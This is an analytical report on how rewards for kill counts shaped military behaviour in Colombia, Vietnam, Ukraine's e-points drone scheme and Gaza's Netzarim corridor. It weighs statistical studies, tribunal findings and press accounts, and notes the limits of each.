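| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed and reported as rebels | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Rebels killed | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |
| Guerrilla attacks | 0.957 | 0.325 | 0.220 |
| Brigades under colonels | 10.6% | 22.4% | 44.3% |

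While the incentives were in place, killings of civilians rose more than ninefold and killings of rebels fell by almost a third. The fall was partly because the guerrillas withdrew to more remote areas. Accidents in combat are a poor explanation for the rise in civilian killings, because such accidents should have become less common.

Across municipalities, false-positive killings rose significantly more where colonels led a larger share of the brigades and where courts were weaker. Killings of rebels did not rise more where courts were weaker, which fits the false-positive killings being deliberate murders better than it fits their being accidents.

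Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that if generals had led every brigade, there would have been about 6 per cent fewer civilian deaths, or 72 of the 1,181 in their data for the whole period. Bringing every municipality's courts up to the best level would have prevented about 112 deaths, or 9.5 per cent. Having only generals in command would have reduced the number of rebels killed by about 2 per cent, while better courts would have slightly increased it. These estimates suggest that the army could have protected some civilians without losing much military effectiveness.

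Seventy-two deaths is a small number compared with a ninefold rise, partly because colonels led fewer than a quarter of the brigades in those years. Averaged over only the municipalities they commanded, the deaths come to roughly 0.06 extra per municipality each year, compared with an average of 0.21 deaths across all municipalities. The comparison also can't measure any effect the rewards had on colonels and generals alike, which Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge may be much larger.

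The stronger incentives brought no discernible gain in security. Guerrilla and paramilitary attacks did not fall more in municipalities with more colonels, and government forces attacked armed groups less often there. The estimate for guerrilla attacks is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, a fall of about three percentage points in the yearly chance of an attack.

Defenders of Uribe's policy could also cite the two-thirds fall in guerrilla attacks across the country. The study removes such national changes before comparing municipalities, so it cannot show whether the larger army, the rewards or something else caused the fall. Its results do count against the claim that stronger rewards for kills made a particular place safer.

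The colonels may have damaged the courts too. In municipalities with more colonels, a growing share of complaints was against judicial officials during the incentive years. Officers who stood to benefit from failed investigations had a reason to obstruct them, and some did try to corrupt or block them. But these municipalities already differed from others in 2002, before the incentives began. That difference disappears when Acemoglu and colleagues drop the most extreme observations, and they treat the result with some caution.

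### Doubts about the comparison

Acemoglu and colleagues warn that their estimates "do not correspond to causal effects", because something else may have changed in the colonels' areas at the same time. The most obvious concern is that the army sent colonels to more violent places, but the researchers found little relation between earlier levels of conflict and where colonels served. Mobile brigades were an exception, since colonels always led them and they operated in difficult areas, but regular brigades under colonels also had more false-positive killings.

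The result for colonels is less robust than the result for courts. Without adjustments for differences between municipalities, such as population, poverty and coca growing, it is usually smaller and not statistically significant. Some of the areas were also already changing differently before 2003. When the researchers allowed each municipality its own long-term trend, the estimate for courts hardly changed, but the estimate for colonels shrank by 30 to 50 per cent and remained significant only if they assumed that the incentives had grown steadily stronger.

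Colonels led less than 1 per cent of the brigades in 2003 and 2004, so almost all the evidence about them comes from 2005 onwards. The data record where a killing took place but not which brigade was responsible. Following the same officers before and after promotion would have been better, but only 13 of the 158 commanders had led a brigade as both colonel and general.

The end of the incentives provides a further test. In 2008 the press reported that the army had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha. The government then amended Directive 29, removed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors. False-positive killings fell by 96 per cent. The gap in killings between areas under colonels and areas under generals also disappeared, even though the share of brigades led by colonels had doubled. If the gap had arisen because colonels were worse at disciplining their troops, it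 should have persisted.

This test is less helpful for choosing a remedy, because the rewards, press attention, dismissals and prosecutions all changed at about the same time, and any of these changes could have deterred the killings. The fighting also declined, and rebel deaths fell by 79 per cent. Colombia shows that an army can stop such killings quickly, but not that changing the reward alone would have been enough.

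### The peace tribunal's findings

After its 2016 peace agreement with FARC, Colombia created a tribunal called the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP, from its Spanish initials). The tribunal's investigators could examine military records and question the people involved, so they could establish what commanders had asked for. Acemoglu and colleagues had to infer this from patterns of deaths.

The tribunal first dealt with particular units and regions. JEP's *Auto No. 128 de 2021* (2021) concerns killings by members of the La Popa artillery battalion between January 2002 and July 2005, and JEP's *Auto SUB D* (2023) concerns the Fourth Brigade in eastern Antioquia in 2002 and 2003. Both periods ended before the ministry issued Directive 29, so the directive's written scale of payments cannot have started the killings. In April 2025 the tribunal charged 28 people over the spread of the killings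 on the Caribbean coast, which JEP (2025) describes as the work of a criminal plan.

In November 2026 the tribunal issued a nationwide order identifying ten retired generals as among those most responsible for the spread of the killings between 2005 and 2008, according to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026). They had held posts in divisions, a joint command on the Caribbean coast, the army's inspectorate and its top command.

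According to the order, the killings at first had several causes, including hostility to people whom soldiers associated with the guerrillas, collusion with paramilitary groups, and pressure for results. The tribunal found that a de facto policy from 2005 to 2008 made combat kills the main indicator of success. The killings then spread across the country, with the common purpose of making military operations look successful.

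In the order, which is not a conviction, the tribunal called on seven of the generals to acknowledge responsibility. The other three had repeatedly said they would not, so the tribunal sent their cases to its prosecutors for adversarial proceedings. One of the three is Mario Montoya, who commanded the army from 2006 to 2008.

Some cases against lower-ranking defendants have gone further. El Espectador's *La JEP deja en firme sus dos primeras sentencias* (2026) reported that the tribunal's first sentence for false-positive killings, against former members of La Popa, became final in July 2026. In November the tribunal sentenced five more former soldiers for crimes against 35 victims. Their sentences total almost thirty years of restorative work, according to Diario Libre's *Identifican a 10 generales como máximos responsables de ejecución de civiles* (2026).

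The tribunal established the circumstances in which soldiers killed 2,702 people between 2002 and 2008, including 856 in 2007, the worst year. Its analysts also compiled the names of 7,961 victims from 1990 to 2016 by merging official and non-governmental databases with reports and testimony. Pulzo's *JEP actualiza cifra de víctimas de falsos positivos en Colombia* (2026) presents this larger figure as a revised total, but the tribunal has not necessarily established the circumstances of each of those deaths.

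The CINEP data contain 1,513 deaths from 1988 to 2011, while the tribunal has established 2,077 for 2005 to 2008 alone, which suggests that CINEP missed many victims. The comparisons between municipalities would still be sound if it missed deaths evenly across the country, but if it missed more of them where courts were weak and witnesses were afraid, the study would understate how much courts mattered.

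The tribunal blames generals, while the statistical study finds more killings under colonels. Both can be right, because senior generals may have demanded kills from every brigade, and colonels, who had more to gain, may have delivered more of them. In that case, brigades under generals were also under pressure, and comparing them with brigades under colonels would understate the effect of that pressure.

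The tribunal received 827 voluntary statements and 63 sworn ones for the case. Soldiers who admit their part may have a motive to blame their superiors, but the tribunal also compared its findings with operational, intelligence and command records. Its findings are therefore better evidence of what senior officers did than the statistics, which are more useful for testing whether killings varied with the strength of the incentive across hundreds of places.

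### How a computer graded hamlets in Vietnam

From 1967, American district advisers graded South Vietnam's hamlets, the small settlements that made up its villages, from A for very secure to E for very insecure. Two studies in 1968 found that these subjective grades did not always match conditions, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system. In the revised Hamlet Evaluation System, advisers and their subordinates collected answers to 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some monthly and some quarterly, and a computer turned the answers into a grade. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed the computer's calculations.

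The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and scored each group separately. It began by treating the five grades as equally likely. It then updated those probabilities with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, using a table of how probable each answer was in a hamlet of each grade.

For example, an adviser might answer that no armed insurgents had entered a hamlet. Suppose the table gave this answer a probability of 80 per cent in an A hamlet, 60 in a B, 30 in a C, 20 in a D and 10 in an E. The probabilities of the five grades would then become 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent. The program counted an A as 5 points, a B as 4, and so on down to 1 for an E, so the expected score would be

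0.40 × 5 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.9.

After processing all the answers in a group, the program rounded the result to a whole number. Here 3.9 would become 4, or B.

The program then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one remained. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down. A hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.49 would have them rounded to 5 and 4, which combine to make 4, or B. If the second score were 4.50, both would round to 5 and the hamlet would receive an A.

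The probabilities in the tables were partly arbitrary. To get them, the designers surveyed officers, whose answers varied widely, then discarded the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. Even so, large changes in a hamlet's score corresponded to real changes in security.

Military planners received only the final grade for each hamlet. They considered it alongside factors such as enemy movements and the positions of friendly troops when they allocated air strikes in advance. A worse grade made a strike more likely.

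### Hamlets on either side of a threshold

Planners tended to bomb places where the insurgency was already strong, so bombed hamlets might later have had more insurgents than others even if the bombing had no effect. Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by comparing hamlets just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above it. The two groups had almost the same security, but planners saw different letter grades for them.

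The computer had never printed or stored the unrounded scores, so Dell and Querubin recalculated them from the advisers' answers and the probability tables. The answers survived on data tapes that a court had subpoenaed in a lawsuit involving IBM. Dell and Querubin found the tables among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. With both, they could reproduce every rounded score on the tapes.

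In the quarter after the computer issued a grade, air or artillery fire struck near homes more often in hamlets just below a threshold than in those just above it. The share of months with a strike was 5.4 percentage points higher, and the average share was 28 per cent. Over the period until the American withdrawal, the difference was 4.4 points and the average was 26 per cent.

Dell and Querubin estimated the effect of the bombing essentially by dividing the difference in hamlets' outcomes by the difference in how often they were hit. For example, if hamlets below the threshold had 4 points more bombing and were 2 points more likely to have a guerrilla squad, each extra point of bombing would add half a point to the likelihood of having a squad. The table gives their estimates of how outcomes up to the withdrawal changed when a hamlet went from no strikes to the average number.

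| Outcome | Average | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Hamlet belongs to the more secure group | 68% | −17 points |
| Armed insurgents present | 19% | +15 points |
| Guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Insurgents' political organisation active | 25% | +25 points |
| Insurgent attack | 16% | +9 points |

The bombing also weakened the government it was meant to support. Local authorities became 25 percentage points less likely to collect taxes, access to primary school fell by 16 points, and participation in non-communist civic organisations fell by 13 points. Some American strategists had expected bombing to drive people out of the countryside and into cities, where the government could control them, but few people seem to have left.

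Dell and Querubin think that bombs that hit civilians turned the survivors against the government. Many insurgents were part-time fighters who lived among their neighbours, and one common type of bomber dropped half its bombs more than 447 feet from the target. The squads that became more common consisted of local people, so insurgent troops moving in from elsewhere cannot alone explain the increase. The statistics cannot establish why each recruit joined. Grief, anger at the government and the loss of a livelihood could all have contributed.

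Bombing made a hamlet less secure, advisers reported this in the next quarter's answers, and the computer lowered the hamlet's score. Planners who saw the lower score were more likely to bomb the hamlet again. Each step was a reasonable response to the information available, but the result was more bombing of places that bombing had already made less secure.

Several checks support the causal claim. Hamlets on either side of a threshold had similar histories of bombing and insurgent attacks before they received their grades. In 1969, when the computer calculated scores but nobody distributed them, hamlets just below a threshold were bombed no more than those just above. The grade also had no detectable immediate effect on ground operations, naval attacks or development teams, so these are unlikely to explain the difference.

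Advisers supplied both the scores and much of the evidence about what happened afterwards, and they might have described a hamlet differently once they knew aircraft had bombed it. Military records and public opinion surveys, which other people compiled, show similar patterns.

The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction. The margin of error puts the 17-point loss of security between about 4 and 29 points, and the estimate for insurgent attacks is even less certain. The threshold changed bombing by only 4.4 points, so the figures in the table are the observed differences multiplied by about six, on the assumption that each additional strike did the same harm.

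The results also apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly worse grade. Planners would have attacked a known enemy headquarters whatever its grade, and such attacks may have had better results. Dell and Querubin's estimates are most relevant when a military has many more aircraft than good intelligence about targets.

The same study also compares hamlets on either side of a boundary between US Army and Marine Corps areas. The army relied on heavy firepower and measured itself by body counts, days of large operations and ammunition used. The marines put small units in villages, worked with local police and favoured measures of that work. Hamlets just inside the marines' area suffered fewer insurgent attacks, and people there thought better of the Americans and of their own government. This is weaker evidence than the rounding comparison because the two services differed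 in other ways, and it can't separate the effect of the measures from that of the tactics.

### Gaming in Colombia, feedback in Vietnam

Some advisers may have tried to game the hamlet scores. David Donovan, who saw the answers being collected during his tour in Vietnam, wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers rushed the job and inflated the answers to show progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that this was widespread, since scores tended to worsen over the period they studied.

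They also found no unusual cluster of hamlets just above the thresholds, where manipulated scores would probably have collected if advisers had known how to reach a better grade. But advisers could not see the unrounded scores, and the probability tables were classified. The absence of a cluster therefore rules out precise manipulation, but advisers may still have habitually given overly optimistic answers. That habit would have affected hamlets on both sides of a threshold, so it would not explain why those just below did worse after the bombing.

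The bombing in Vietnam would have strengthened the insurgents even if an inspector had checked all 169 answers for every hamlet and found them accurate. Planners used the grade as a sign of where the enemy was, and it was a fairly good one, but it did not measure whether bombing would improve matters.

Colombian soldiers received rewards for kills and raised their count by murdering people it was never meant to include. Independent investigators, better courts and rewards that did not depend on kills could all have reduced that incentive. American planners in Vietnam needed a different check, a comparison of what happened to similar hamlets with and without bombing. Most of the data for it were already on computer tapes in Saigon and Washington.

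## Ukraine's points for confirmed drone strikes

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus, better known as e-points, is the strongest current case that an army can make a kill count useful. It rewards units with equipment for kills, but only after analysts in Kyiv have watched a video of the strike. In Colombia, the soldiers who claimed a reward for a kill also supplied the body, the weapon and the account of the fight. Ukrainian officials also adjust the reward for each type of target as the war changes.

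### From a video to a new drone

Ukraine introduced the scheme in August 2024. A crew films its strike and uploads the footage to DELTA, the military's shared digital map of the battlefield. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. An attack drone's video cuts out on impact, so a surveillance drone may film the result.

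Analysts check thousands of these claimed hits a day. In the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, one analyst says they sort results into "hit" and "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points. Units spend their points on Brave1 Market, a government website that sells drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment. They order directly from the manufacturer, and the defence ministry pays.

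In *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, Shevko (2025) describes a soldier writing a tally on a whiteboard: three armoured vehicles, eleven infantrymen and two motorcycles. At 12 points for each soldier killed, the infantrymen alone would now earn the unit 132 points, enough to buy about a hundred basic attack drones at one reported price of 1.3 points each.

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in his speech *Ukraine Must Maintain Leadership and Prevail in Every Cycle of Technological Development* (2026) that drones hit 819,737 targets in 2025. By late April 2026, about 95 per cent of drone units had joined the ePoints scheme, and suppliers had delivered more than 181,000 items that year, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). These deliveries, about 1,600 items a day, were in addition to what the units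 received from central supply.

In August the defence ministry put the market's first-year orders at $1 billion and said about 500,000 systems had been delivered to more than 400 units. A Euromaidan Press report on what units buy there gives a total of over $2 billion by November (Mukhina, 2026).

### What each target earns

The government classifies the full list of point values, so the known figures come from ministers' posts and press reports. The table shows values that Ronald Alcala, a US Army colonel who teaches law at West Point, gathered for the Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026).

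| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Soldier wounded | 8 |
| Soldier killed | 12 |
| Drone operator wounded | 15 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 |
| Tank damaged | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Mobile rocket launcher destroyed | up to 70 |

Killing a Russian soldier once earned 2 points. Officials raised this to 6 as Russia began sending small groups forward on foot or on motorbikes, then doubled it to 12 in September 2025. NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* reported in May 2026 that a kill still earned 12 points and that wounding a soldier earned 8. Destroying a tank once earned as many points as killing 20 soldiers. If the tank's value has not changed, destroying one now earns little more than killing three.

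Officials have since used the same method for other targets. In April 2026 the defence ministry announced that killing a drone operator would earn twice as many points as killing an infantryman. The values reported in January already had roughly this ratio, so either the announcement changed little or the earlier figures were wrong. The latest change came on 4 December 2026. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports that short-range air defence units will earn five times as many points for a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 as for a piston-engined attack drone.

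The scheme also began to reward work other than drone strikes. Officials first added reconnaissance and missions by ground robots, then snipers, army aviation and the mobile crews who shoot down drones, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system*. Evacuating a wounded soldier by ground robot earns more points than hitting an infantry position. Units can also earn extra points for inventive uses of unmanned systems. The ministry hopes these bonuses will help it find and spread good tactics.

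### The government's case

Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme as digital minister and later became defence minister, told the BBC that its purpose was "quality data, the mathematics of war", and better use of limited resources. The data are better than the US Army's in Vietnam, where almost everyone who could check a body count gained from a high one. Ukrainian analysts do not belong to the unit making the claim, and they can see the target in the footage it submits. A commander who invented 250 bodies, as Norman Schwarzkopf said he did, would have no footage to support the claim.

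The analysts still work for a government that wants a high total. Fedorov's ministry sets the points, checks the claims and publishes the results, and there is no sign of an outside audit. Video also shows more reliably that a drone hit someone than that the person died. An analyst may have to judge from a picture of a man lying still whether he is dead, which changes the score by 4 points.

Fast delivery is another argument for the system. United24 Media, a government-run outlet, reported an average delivery time of ten days in August 2025, and by November 2026 items in stock were arriving in about eight days. Units choose what suits their part of the front and leave reviews for other buyers. The system especially benefits crews without a famous name or wealthy donors, who no longer need to raise money from the public for drones.

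The BBC contacted more than a dozen units and received mixed replies. Several soldiers confirmed that the equipment matters to them. Volodymyr, of the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade, called points "a way to make up for what we lose". A soldier of the 22nd Mechanised Brigade said his exhausted comrades responded to little else. Another soldier thought the scheme did not address the deeper problem of morale, since points would not stop people deserting.

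The most original part of the scheme is that it steers hundreds of units by changing the rewards, without giving each unit an order. In *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026), Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says that the changes encouraged units along the whole front to pursue more difficult targets, "and I think that's having effects". This is an informed opinion, but she offers no before-and-after figures to support it.

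The reward for captures has the clearest logic. A crew certain of killing a soldier for 12 points can expect more points from trying to capture him for 120 if the chance of success is above 10 per cent, ignoring the extra time and danger. Soldiers in the Colombian brigade whose commander wanted to hear only about killings would have had no such incentive to take prisoners.

The rewards go mainly to units, so a soldier cannot earn leave by killing someone. But soldiers can also receive personal rewards separate from the points. ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news agency, quotes a serviceman who says that drone crews regularly receive cash for destroyed equipment, usually within a month or two if their commanders submit the paperwork promptly.

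### Crowded targets and unrewarded work

Soldiers have described several kinds of gaming. One who called himself Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits. He also said they deliberately attacked already disabled Russian vehicles to earn more points. A second strike can be useful, because mechanics may repair a damaged vehicle, as the North Vietnamese did with trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. But it is wasteful if the vehicle is beyond repair and the drone could have hit something else.

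dev.ua's *It reminds me of football in the yard* collected complaints that others made in August 2025 in reply to a post by Fedorov. A man who described himself as a soldier compared the scheme to a schoolyard match in which whoever gets the ball runs for goal without passing. He wrote that reconnaissance crews earned no points at the time, but that when they found a target, "everything and everyone flies there", and friendly drones had sometimes collided and exploded. Another user said they had often heard from servicemen that units now shared less information. A third thought that commanders were competing for places in the ranking.

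These complaints are evidence that some gaming happened, though dev.ua did not confirm who the commenters were, and the remark about sharing information is hearsay. Nobody has published figures for duplicate strikes, rejected claims or collisions, so the share of drones wasted by gaming is unknown. Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, applies Goodhart's law to the scheme and warns that pilots may take riskier missions and send several drones at one target. Soldiers' accounts support the warning about crowding, but the warning about riskier missions is conjecture.

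Vitaliy Deynega, who founded a large charity that equips Ukrainian troops, asked in November 2025 why Ukraine was losing towns if its drone crews had become so efficient. He objected that pilots earned points for hitting targets but none for keeping Russian troops from going around Pokrovsk, an eastern city the Russians were trying to take. In his view, quoted in dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints*, priorities had begun to come from a table of coefficients, when commanders should set them according to the fighting in front of them.

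The ministry later added points for several useful tasks that had earned nothing, including reconnaissance, the example in the football comparison. Points for holding a position are harder to add, since a video can show a burning tank but not an attack that Russian commanders called off because the position looked too strong. The ministry has said that it plans to include front-line infantry, whose main job is to hold ground, and it will have to decide what they can film to earn points.

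Deynega also called the scheme a kind of "financial pyramid" because he doubted that the state could supply all the drones that units had earned. Укрінформ's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) reports that Ukraine's National Guard had accumulated more than 1.7 million points worth $195 million, a total that helps explain his concern. At that rate, a point is worth about $115 and the reward for killing a soldier is worth about $1,380.

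ForUA's *У ЗСУ назвали вартість знищення одного окупанта за допомогою дронів* (2026) reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, put the cost of killing one soldier with drones at about $918. If both figures applied to the same unit, it would receive 50% more than it spent on each kill, and the ministry's bill would grow with every round of purchases. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different forces and Brovdi may count costs that points do not cover. But shortages did occur. Fedorov says in *Points for kills* that crews were killing so quickly that Ukraine did not have time to deliver new drones.

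Officials designed the scheme to send equipment to units that already score well, and even reorganised deliveries to get them more drones. This makes sense if a high score reflects skill, but a score also depends on how many Russians attack a unit's part of the front, how well they hide and how many drones the unit had to begin with. A skilled crew in a quiet sector may therefore score lower than an average one in a busy sector. The scheme may have left some positions short of drones when they needed them, but this is conjecture, and central supply should soften the effect.

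### Infantry at the front or trucks behind it

The most serious dispute is over how far behind the front line drones should strike. Ryan O'Leary, an American who commanded a company of foreign volunteers until the summer of 2025, argued publicly that points encouraged Ukrainian pilots to target infantrymen at the front line. Russian drone units were targeting vehicles, communications and drone crews well behind it. He wanted Ukraine to do the same, up to 40 kilometres behind Russian lines.

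Gusiev's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering* also reports two replies. Brovdi confirmed part of the complaint, saying that his forces hit targets at an average depth of only 1.44 kilometres and that infantry made up 39 per cent of the targets, compared with 30 per cent in his plan. But he blamed the generals commanding each part of the front, who all asked his crews to attack infantry, and a shortage of units, which covered less than a third of the line.

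The other reply came from Oleksandr Karpyuk, a reconnaissance officer in O'Leary's former brigade. He thought O'Leary was essentially right about the priority, but doubted that Ukraine had the crews or technology to follow it. In 2023 the brigade had kept surveillance drones over the Russian rear and sent attack drones to hunt vehicles there. Since then, Russian forces had learned to jam the two frequencies that most Ukrainian attack drones used for video, and to shoot down surveillance drones within 15 or 20 minutes.

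Brovdi's figures show the pattern but not its cause, because points, generals' requests and Russian jamming would each lead to more strikes on infantry close to the front. If points were the main cause, infantry's share of strikes should have jumped after September 2025, when the points for hitting infantry doubled, and jumped most in units that depended on points for their drones. The ministry has the records to check this.

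It also plans to remedy this by basing points partly on the range of the strike, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*. Awarding more points for distant targets could encourage crews who can reach them but prefer not to. It would do little for a crew whose video signal fails after a few kilometres, though it might give that crew a reason to buy better drones.

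### Surrendering soldiers, the wounded and civilians

In April 2026 the Spartan Brigade, a National Guard unit, submitted a video in which a Russian soldier in a field notices an attack drone just before it reaches him. He throws his hands above his head and starts to run before the picture cuts out, and a second video shows his body.

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or who is too badly hurt to defend himself. Raised hands may express such an intention, but the soldier was also running, and he may have panicked. The Washington Post described the videos but could not independently verify them, and it did not call the killing unlawful. It is also not known whether the brigade received its points. Still, the brigade entered the footage in the competition and evidently did not expect it to count against the claim.

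In the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), the American military lawyers Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski argue that filming strikes can improve compliance with the law because it creates a permanent record that investigators can examine. They admit that crews may not submit questionable footage and may fire on incomplete information to earn points. The record protects people only if the analysts who award points also look for crimes and report them. Bird and Lukomski presume that only lawful strikes earn points, but they do not describe a check for this.

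The point values give a crew a strong reason to accept a surrender if it can arrange one, which is sometimes possible without infantry. Zelensky said in April that Russian soldiers had surrendered a position to drones and ground robots alone, though he gave no place or date. If capture looks impossible, however, the crew earns 4 more points for killing a soldier than for wounding him, enough for three basic drones. It therefore has a small reason to strike a wounded man again, even when he can no longer fight.

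Alcala considers the scheme lawful because it rewards attacks that the law already permits and does not deny enemy soldiers their protections. The scheme is harder to reconcile with the British military manual, which prohibits "offers of rewards for the killing or wounding of all enemies" but allows rewards for capturing them unharmed. American, Canadian and German manuals do not contain this rule, and Alcala thinks that narrower bans on attacking the helpless and refusing to accept surrender have largely replaced it.

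The legal studies and press investigations of e-points document no case of a crew unlawfully killing a surrendering or wounded soldier for points, or killing a civilian and claiming a soldier. This is only weak evidence that such killings do not happen, because the military holds the footage and journalists see what units choose to show them. The opportunity to pass off civilians as soldiers is probably smaller than it was in the Mekong Delta, since two uniformed armies face each other across a front. But some civilians still live within range of the drones, and blurred footage may not show whether a person is a civilian or a soldier.

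### Why more recorded hits may not mean more hits

Ukrainian officials told The Guardian that drone teams in the scheme killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025 (*Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'*, 2025). According to Zelensky, Ukrainian units killed or badly wounded 35,000 in December. Total recorded hits also rose, from an average of about 68,000 a month in 2025 to more than 151,000 in March 2026. Fedorov said that raising the points for enemy personnel had "paid off". *War Games* (Shuster, 2025) relays a claim that the scheme doubled drone units' kill count.

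The number of units taking part also rose, from 95 in August 2025 to 400 by early November, according to the officials who spoke to The Guardian. If every unit had hit 100 targets a month both before and after joining, this growth alone would have raised the recorded total from 9,500 to 40,000, with no increase in Russian casualties. Other officials were already reporting participation of 90 per cent or more that summer, so it is unclear how many units joined that autumn. Units already in the scheme also had more reason to film and upload hits they might previously have left unrecorded.

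Some of the rise was probably real, but the scheme may not have caused it. Russian commanders were sending more small groups of infantry forward, which gave drone crews more people to attack. Russian losses also tend to increase in autumn and winter, when trees have fewer leaves to hide troops. By the spring, the scheme also covered more kinds of work. The casualty totals may not cover the same units, since the September figure covers competing drone teams and Zelensky's covers "our units".

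E-points very likely had some effect, since they supplied hundreds of thousands of drones and other systems to crews who knew how to use them. Researchers could measure the effect by studying changes in points that apply to one type of target but not to a similar one. The December 2026 change offers such a test. If the larger reward for jet drones works, air defence units should begin to shoot down a larger share of them, while their success against piston-engined drones stays about the same or falls. The share matters more than the number because Russia may send more jet drones. New interceptors could still distort the comparison if they arrived in the same weeks.

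### Fifty thousand a month

In January 2026 Fedorov announced that Ukraine aimed to "kill 50,000 Russians per month". Zelensky gave the same number six days later, but for losses, which in his figures include the badly wounded. He wanted monthly losses to exceed the reinforcements Russia could send, which is Westmoreland's crossover point. In December, March and April the monthly total was about 35,000, or 70 per cent of the goal.

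Ukraine can judge its progress better than Westmoreland could, because it has video of many of the casualties. But it is still uncertain how many of those casualties are permanent losses. Emil Kastehelmi, an analyst with the Black Bird Group in Finland, points out that the totals do not separate the dead from the wounded, some of whom may return to the front. If 10,000 of a month's 35,000 casualties eventually returned, Russia would have permanently lost 25,000 men, and recruiting 30,000 a month would more than replace them.

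Fedorov said in May that for five months in a row Russia had lost more troops than it could mobilise. Franz-Stefan Gady, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, thought it reasonable to assume that losses exceeded recruitment but did not see the Russian force shrinking significantly. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment thought that the losses were preventing Russia from building reserves but that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war.

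The territorial results were mixed. Russian forces took 4,336 square kilometres in 2025, the year of the 819,737 hits, though they might have taken much more without those hits. By May 2026 their advance had slowed, and Ukraine had reportedly retaken nearly 189 square kilometres in 30 days.

Zelensky described 50,000 as the level at which Russia would begin to reconsider what it was fighting for. Drone footage cannot show how close the Kremlin is to that decision, and American leaders misjudged how close Hanoi was to a similar one. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has said his biggest mistake was believing that killing Russian soldiers could stop Russia. In the speech that set the goal, Zelensky warned that Russian losses could not be the only objective. He also asked for more attacks on supplies and drone operators, and better defences against Russian drones.

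### Footage as training data

Ukrainian officials say they use the verified strike data to train AI models and develop software for analysing combat, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). They did not say whether any of these models choose targets.

The footage would be risky to use for training a model to choose targets. Crews upload the strikes for which they want points, so the collection must show many people whom crews attacked and few whom they watched and left alone. A model needs examples of both to learn when not to fire. It could also learn the point values in force when the crews made their choices, and keep favouring infantry after the ministry had decided that drone operators mattered more.

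## Kill zones in Gaza and target tallies in Iran

Israeli soldiers who served in the Netzarim corridor in Gaza say commanders there counted people as enemies simply because they had crossed a line, whereas Ukrainian analysts watch footage of a strike before awarding points for it. The corridor is the closest recent case of soldiers pursuing area denial and a kill count together.

### An unmarked line

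Israel invaded Gaza after Hamas, the armed Palestinian group that governed the territory, led the attack of 7 October 2023. Israeli troops cut a corridor across Gaza to the Mediterranean, moved the residents out, and demolished their homes to make way for roads and bases. A deputy brigade commander told The Times of Israel that soldiers need empty ground around them to have time to respond to an attack. The newspaper found it unclear why this required 47 square kilometres.

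In December 2024, the Israeli daily Haaretz published *‘No Civilians–Everyone’s a Terrorist’* (Kubovich, 2024), which quotes unnamed career officers, reservists and other soldiers about the corridor. They described a line north of the corridor that was on no map and in no written order, and said they had orders to shoot anyone who crossed it. One officer said the kill zone extended "as far as a sniper can see", and a soldier said its edge could move 500 metres overnight. Even troops in ambush positions did not always know where the line was. A commander said people in Gaza had learned to avoid places where dogs gathered, because the dogs came to eat the bodies.

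One soldier described guards firing dozens of bullets at someone approaching from the south, who turned out to be a boy of about 16. An intelligence officer collected the boy's phone and photographs of his body, and within hours the soldiers learned he did not belong to Hamas. That evening their battalion commander still congratulated them on killing a terrorist and said he hoped they would kill ten more the next day. When someone objected that the boy had been unarmed, the commander replied that "anyone crossing the line is a terrorist, no exceptions, no civilians".

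Divisions also competed over the totals. An officer in Division 252, which held the corridor until early November, blamed this on the military's public announcements of enemy dead. If one division killed 150 people, he said, the next aimed for 200. Another officer recalled the military's spokesperson announcing that the division had killed more than 200 militants, although intelligence staff had confirmed only ten of them as known Hamas operatives.

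The military announced the full number after confirming about one death in twenty. The other 190 were not necessarily civilians, because intelligence staff could confirm only people they already knew about and soldiers could not always photograph the bodies.

The military rejected the report. It said that forces in the corridor followed established procedures and approved orders, attacked only military objectives, took many steps to limit harm to civilians, and investigated suspected violations. One officer had accused the division's commander, Brigadier General Yehuda Vach, of saying there were no innocents in Gaza. The military told the news agency AFP that Vach had not made the statements attributed to him, according to *Israel media report accuses troops of indiscriminate killing of Gaza civilians*, which adds that nobody could independently verify the allegations.

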